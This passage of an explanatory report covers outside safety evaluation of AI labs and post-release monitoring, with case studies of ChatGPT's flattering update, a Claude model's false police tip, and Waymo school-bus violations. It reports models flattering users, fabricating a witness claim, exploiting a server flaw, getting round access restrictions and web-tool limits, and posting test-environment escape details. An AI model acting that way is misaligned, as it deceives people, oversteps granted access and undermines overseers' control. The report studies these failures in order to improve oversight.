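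Contact with employees is the most contentious issue. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told MPR News that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal chat. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. These restrictions are likely to discourage an engineer who thinks a safety test was rigged from telling Apollo.

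OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for this kind of assessment yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman had promised. The quotations from Altman and Transluce strongly support that conclusion. By early December, Nightingale's researchers were already warning, in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

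### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best evidence so far of the value of giving outside reviewers access. Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its February 2026 report argued that its models could not yet automate research. As METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* explains, most of the relevant tests had become too easy, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone.

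A careful reader could have spotted some of those flaws in the published report, but not the next one. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A doubling is the company's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. METR could also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said a speed-up above two was plausible. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

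The public sentence was therefore consistent with Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, and also concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

The same day, METR published its own estimate that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, interpreted this as showing that the company had passed its threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on the models it expected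 to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

The public can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up AI research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and mark where redactions mattered, but readers still have to take its word for those conclusions, which METR considers far from ideal. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, but a company could give the same kind of reason for hiding almost anything embarrassing, and only METR is in a position to say whether Anthropic did.

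METR had worked under stricter terms shortly before, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is to the company's credit in this case, but if it had blocked the review, outsiders would never have learned of it.

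### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also houses some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties could not legally audit the company. METR is also small. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, while a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

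The objections about authority and size are both hard to answer. METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or about half a year's work for one person. The social ties are also a real risk, though METR's published work gives little sign of favouritism. METR called the evidence in one of Anthropic's reports inadequate and suggested a more informative wording for a sensitive number in another. Someone with no ties to the field might have been more independent but missed both problems, because few people can interpret a lab's internal measurements, and many of those who can have worked or made friends at a lab.

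Other candidates have different conflicts of interest. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its role resembles contract work. Anthropic has also chosen the consultancy Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such evaluation. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it earns money by helping customers adopt AI and may not want to alarm them. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

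A law could fix part of this by giving assessors a right of access that the company can't withdraw, paying them from a levy on all developers, and letting a public authority read what the assessors have to redact. Companies would no longer choose who examines them, and assessors could keep the expertise that makes their access useful.

Even with a law, assessors would have to decide what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "auditing" is premature, because companies rarely make precise claims about risk and there are no settled methods for testing them. An accountant can check a company's books against accounting rules, but METR had to decide for itself how to measure whether Anthropic's progress had doubled. Its main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, but other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally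 well, gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

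## How is safety watched and restored after release?

METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and the company may already be using a newer model by the time such a report appears. The codes call for safety throughout a system's life, and the OECD principle also requires that people be able to override, repair or retire a system that misbehaves. To do that, they have to record what the system does, notice when its behaviour changes, and have a way to stop it.

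### What to record

For each dose the heparin assistant suggests, the hospital could record the input data, the model version, the suggestion, the nurse's response, and whether the patient later bled or developed a clot. For an agent, the log should also include each tool the agent used and each action a safeguard blocked. The hospital should log suggestions even when nothing goes wrong, so that it can calculate a failure rate.

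If the laboratory switched to a clotting test that gives longer times for the same blood, the assistant would start suggesting too little heparin for every patient, although nobody had changed its software. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. The hospital could notice the shift within days by comparing this week's average clotting time with last month's, instead of finding out later, after patients had developed clots.

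A change in the inputs doesn't always matter, though. The average clotting time may also change because the ward has admitted sicker patients, whom the assistant handles well. The hospital therefore needs a measure that tracks errors more closely but is still available the same day, such as the share of suggestions that nurses reject.

### A control chart for the heparin assistant

Factories have long used control charts to tell a real change from ordinary variation. Suppose nurses normally reject 4% of the assistant's suggestions, and the assistant makes 500 a week. The hospital expects 20 rejections a week, with a standard deviation of

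√(500 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 4.4

The usual limits are three standard deviations above and below the average, or about 7 and 33 rejections. If the weekly counts are 18, 23, 21, 26, 29 and 34, the chart gives an alarm in the sixth week. Chance alone would cause an alarm only about once in eight years.

A week with only five rejections would also cause an alarm. The assistant may have improved, or the nurses may have stopped checking it.

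This chart is slow to detect small changes. If the true rejection rate rose from 4% to 5%, the hospital would wait about five months, on average, for a week with more than 33 rejections. A cumulative chart is faster. Each week the hospital takes the number of rejections, subtracts 22.5 (halfway between the 20 it expects and the 25 it wants to detect), and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. At 25 rejections a week the total grows by 2.5 a week, so an alarm set at 18 would go off in the eighth week.

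Both charts assume that the rejections are independent, but they may not be. If a nurse rejected a suggestion for one unusual patient every six hours, that patient alone would add 28 rejections in a week. The hospital should check whether an alarm comes from one patient or from the whole ward.

### Stopping a system

An alarm has to reach someone with the authority to act on it. At the hospital, the pharmacist on duty might be allowed to switch off the suggestions immediately, while the drug committee decides when to switch them back on. Nurses must still know how to set the dose without the assistant.

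Some agents act too quickly for this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

A less drastic response is to restrict the system, for instance by letting an agent read a database but not change it. The developer can also roll the system back to an earlier version. This is often the quickest reliable repair because people already know how that version behaves, but the developer must have kept it in working order. If no version is safe enough, the developer has to withdraw the system. None of these steps undoes harm that has already happened, so someone must also find the people affected and tell them.

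In a procedure called FRACAS (failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system), reliability engineers record each failure, find its cause, correct it and check that the correction worked. Pan and colleagues recommend it for AI systems too. Companies under pressure to announce a fix may be tempted to skip the last step.

### What companies have to report

The EU's AI Act makes monitoring a legal duty for high-risk systems. The systems must log events automatically, and providers and the organisations that use them must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs for as long as it is in use. If the system turns out to break the rules, the provider must correct it, disable it, withdraw it (stop its further supply) or recall it (get it back from customers or put it out of use).

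The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents. These include deaths, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. The table compares this duty with others.

| Rules | Who reports | Deadline after learning of the event |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | 15 days for most serious incidents, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach |
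| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developer | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| US order on automated vehicles, as amended in 2025 | Manufacturer or operator | 5 days if someone dies or goes to hospital, the vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag inflates; monthly for other crashes with more than $1,000 of damage |
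| US medical device rules | Manufacturer | 30 days for a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again; 5 working days if the danger requires urgent action |
| EU medical device rules | Manufacturer | 15 days for most serious incidents, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, 2 for a serious threat to public health |

The duties for high-risk systems will have little effect until the delayed rules for those systems start, in December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Makers of medical devices already report incidents under the device rules, so the AI Act requires a separate report from them only if an incident breaches fundamental rights.

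All these deadlines depend on the company knowing about the event. If a patient dies because the X-ray program filed an urgent scan as routine, and the hospital blames the death on a busy night, the manufacturer may never learn that it has anything to report. A company that monitors its system badly will also find fewer incidents to report. The American vehicle order covers only crashes, so it does not require a report when a driverless car speeds past children without hitting them.

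### What incident databases count

Public databases collect events that no law requires anyone to report. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, gathers mainly press reports of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. One entry concerns a lawsuit in which expert testimony for Anthropic contained wrong citations generated by the company's own model, Claude. In another, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reportedly posted details on public websites of how to get out of its test environment. The database counts each of these as one incident, just as it counts a fatal car crash.

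Like those of other incident registries, these totals don't measure the rate of harm. If the number of incidents doubles while use triples, the rate per use has fallen by a third. The totals also depend on what journalists find interesting and what companies admit, so ranking companies by their number of incidents would penalise those that search their logs and publish what they find. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly warns that its database of medical device reports can't be used alone to work out how often a problem occurs.

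The databases are more useful for learning how systems fail. A hospital about to buy a booking agent could search for incidents involving similar agents and add them to its hazard analysis.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The dates below come from *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

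| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Released the update in stages |
| 25–27 April | Monitored early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended |
| Late on 27 April | Changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem quickly |
| 28 April | Began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours |
| 2 May | Published its detailed account |

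OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were new in this update. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that these ratings, combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery.

Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but none of its release tests measured flattery. The company gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' impressions and released the update.

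The trial measured whether people liked the answers, but OpenAI also needed to know whether the answers were good for them. A larger trial of the same kind would not have helped, because if people like flattery, more users would only have made OpenAI more confident that the update was an improvement.

OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is an expert's impression. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to explain each update's known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. In 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of behavioural problems.

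### Claude's false police tip

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the website gave no description. Anthropic had given the model the automated task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but didn't forbid filling in forms.

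Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, after 72 days. It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, and published a report two days later. The police had not noticed the tip themselves. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and that no investigator had received it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". About nine-tenths of that delay passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a stricter reporting deadline alone would have made little difference.

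Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes three other kinds of behaviour. Models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got round restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact". It attributes most of them to persistence, where Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped, but thinks the model in the police case was only producing example content.

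A monitor that looks only for attempts to break out of a test environment would have had difficulty catching the police tip, because the model was allowed to visit the page and used the form as a member of the public would. To catch the problem, a monitor would have to recognise that the model had no information about the murder and that a person might act on the tip.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also built a tool that blocked every case in the report when tested on them. Like a replay of known attacks, this test is weak evidence that the tool would catch new kinds of misbehaviour. Cutting off the internet is a stronger safeguard because it doesn't depend on recognising bad behaviour, but it also makes the evaluations less realistic, which may help models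 tell that they are being tested.

All this happened during evaluations and internal use. The model could affect people outside the company without customers being involved, so monitoring has to start as soon as a system can reach the outside world.

### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, because children may be crossing the road. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its driverless taxis driving around a stopped bus. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six.

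Waymo's cars could slow down or stop for a school bus and then drive on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished installing a software fix in all affected cars on 17 November 2025. On 10 December it filed a recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). A recall of this kind doesn't take cars off the road.

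Eleven months later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete. The inquiry does not mean NHTSA has found that the recall failed, and the total number of incidents isn't public (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*).

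Waymo's fix didn't eliminate the problem, but it may have reduced it. Suppose there were 20 incidents in 40 million miles before the fix and 30 in 180 million miles after it. Most of the incidents would have come after the fix, but the rate would have fallen by two-thirds, from 0.5 to 0.17 per million miles. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, but that is also inconclusive, because a car gets a citation only if a camera or an officer catches it, and few school buses run in the summer.

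A better measure would be the share of stopped school buses that the cars pass illegally. Waymo's cars record their surroundings, so the company may be able to calculate this. If the cars encountered 300 stopped buses after an update and obeyed the law every time, then by the rule of three, the violation rate would be below 1% with 95% confidence. For each version of its software, Waymo could publish how many stopped buses its cars encountered and how many they passed illegally.

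Waymo's low crash rate would not have revealed this problem, because the cars created a hazard but no child happened to be in the way. The company's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

### Noticing a problem and proving the repair

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Users and OpenAI | Anthropic | People outside the company, including schools |
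| How long it took | About two days after the full release | 72 days for the police tip | Unclear, because the date of the first violation isn't public |
| Main response | Restored the earlier version | Cut off internet access and built a blocking tool | Updated the software |
| Evidence that it worked | Long experience with the earlier version | The tool blocked the known cases | Incidents continued, and NHTSA is investigating |

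OpenAI's problem was the easiest to notice because hundreds of millions of people could see the flattery. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints before the company withdrew the update. Only someone checking the spam was likely to see a false tip. Developers need to search actively for problems that few people can see, and Anthropic did so late.

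OpenAI also had the easiest repair, because it could go back to a version that people had used with less of this problem, or none. Waymo may not have had an earlier version that handled school buses correctly, so it had to write a new one, which needed new evidence. The update changed one behaviour in cars that were otherwise performing well, which may explain why the company kept them running. It could still have kept them away from school bus routes at the start and end of the school day until it had that evidence, though it would have lost some fares.

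### Harm that monitoring misses

Companies can keep quiet about incidents. Bot Mutiny reports that Google's Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a security test in May 2026, and that Google did not disclose this until the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. People who are harmed may not know that an AI system was involved. A job applicant who gets a rejection letter can't tell whether a program ranked her too low, so the employer would have to look for such errors itself, for example by having people reassess a random sample of rejected applications.

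Control charts can miss slow harms because they detect changes. If a chatbot has made some of its users more isolated since the day it was released, that harm is already part of the baseline. The Biggish's *Anthropic finds AI assistants distort reality in 1-in-1,300 conversations* describes an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, in which Anthropic looked for signs that the model was reinforcing false beliefs or making personal decisions for people. At a million conversations a day, the rate in the headline would mean about 770 cases daily. The analysis also found that such patterns became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. But conversations alone can't show what people did afterwards. To learn that, researchers would have to follow willing users for months and compare them with similar people who use the chatbot less.

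Better monitoring also means more surveillance. The conversations that would reveal emotional dependence are among the most private that people have. A developer can have software read them and report only the totals, and delete the text after a short time. But then investigators can't check whether the software was right or find the people who need a warning. The case for keeping detailed records is strong for a hospital's dosing assistant, because hospitals already keep them for treatment and have rules on who may read them. It is weaker for a chatbot whose users never agreed to have anything like a medical record kept.

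When a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it gives up most of these tools. It receives no logs from other people's computers and can't force anyone to install a correction. It can remove the model from its own website, but the copies remain, including any whose safeguards people have removed. Open release does have one safety advantage, because a user such as a hospital can keep running the exact version it tested without the developer changing it. The hospital then has to do the monitoring that the developer would otherwise have done. A developer that plans to publish its weights could first offer the model only through its own servers for several months, while it can still switch the model off.
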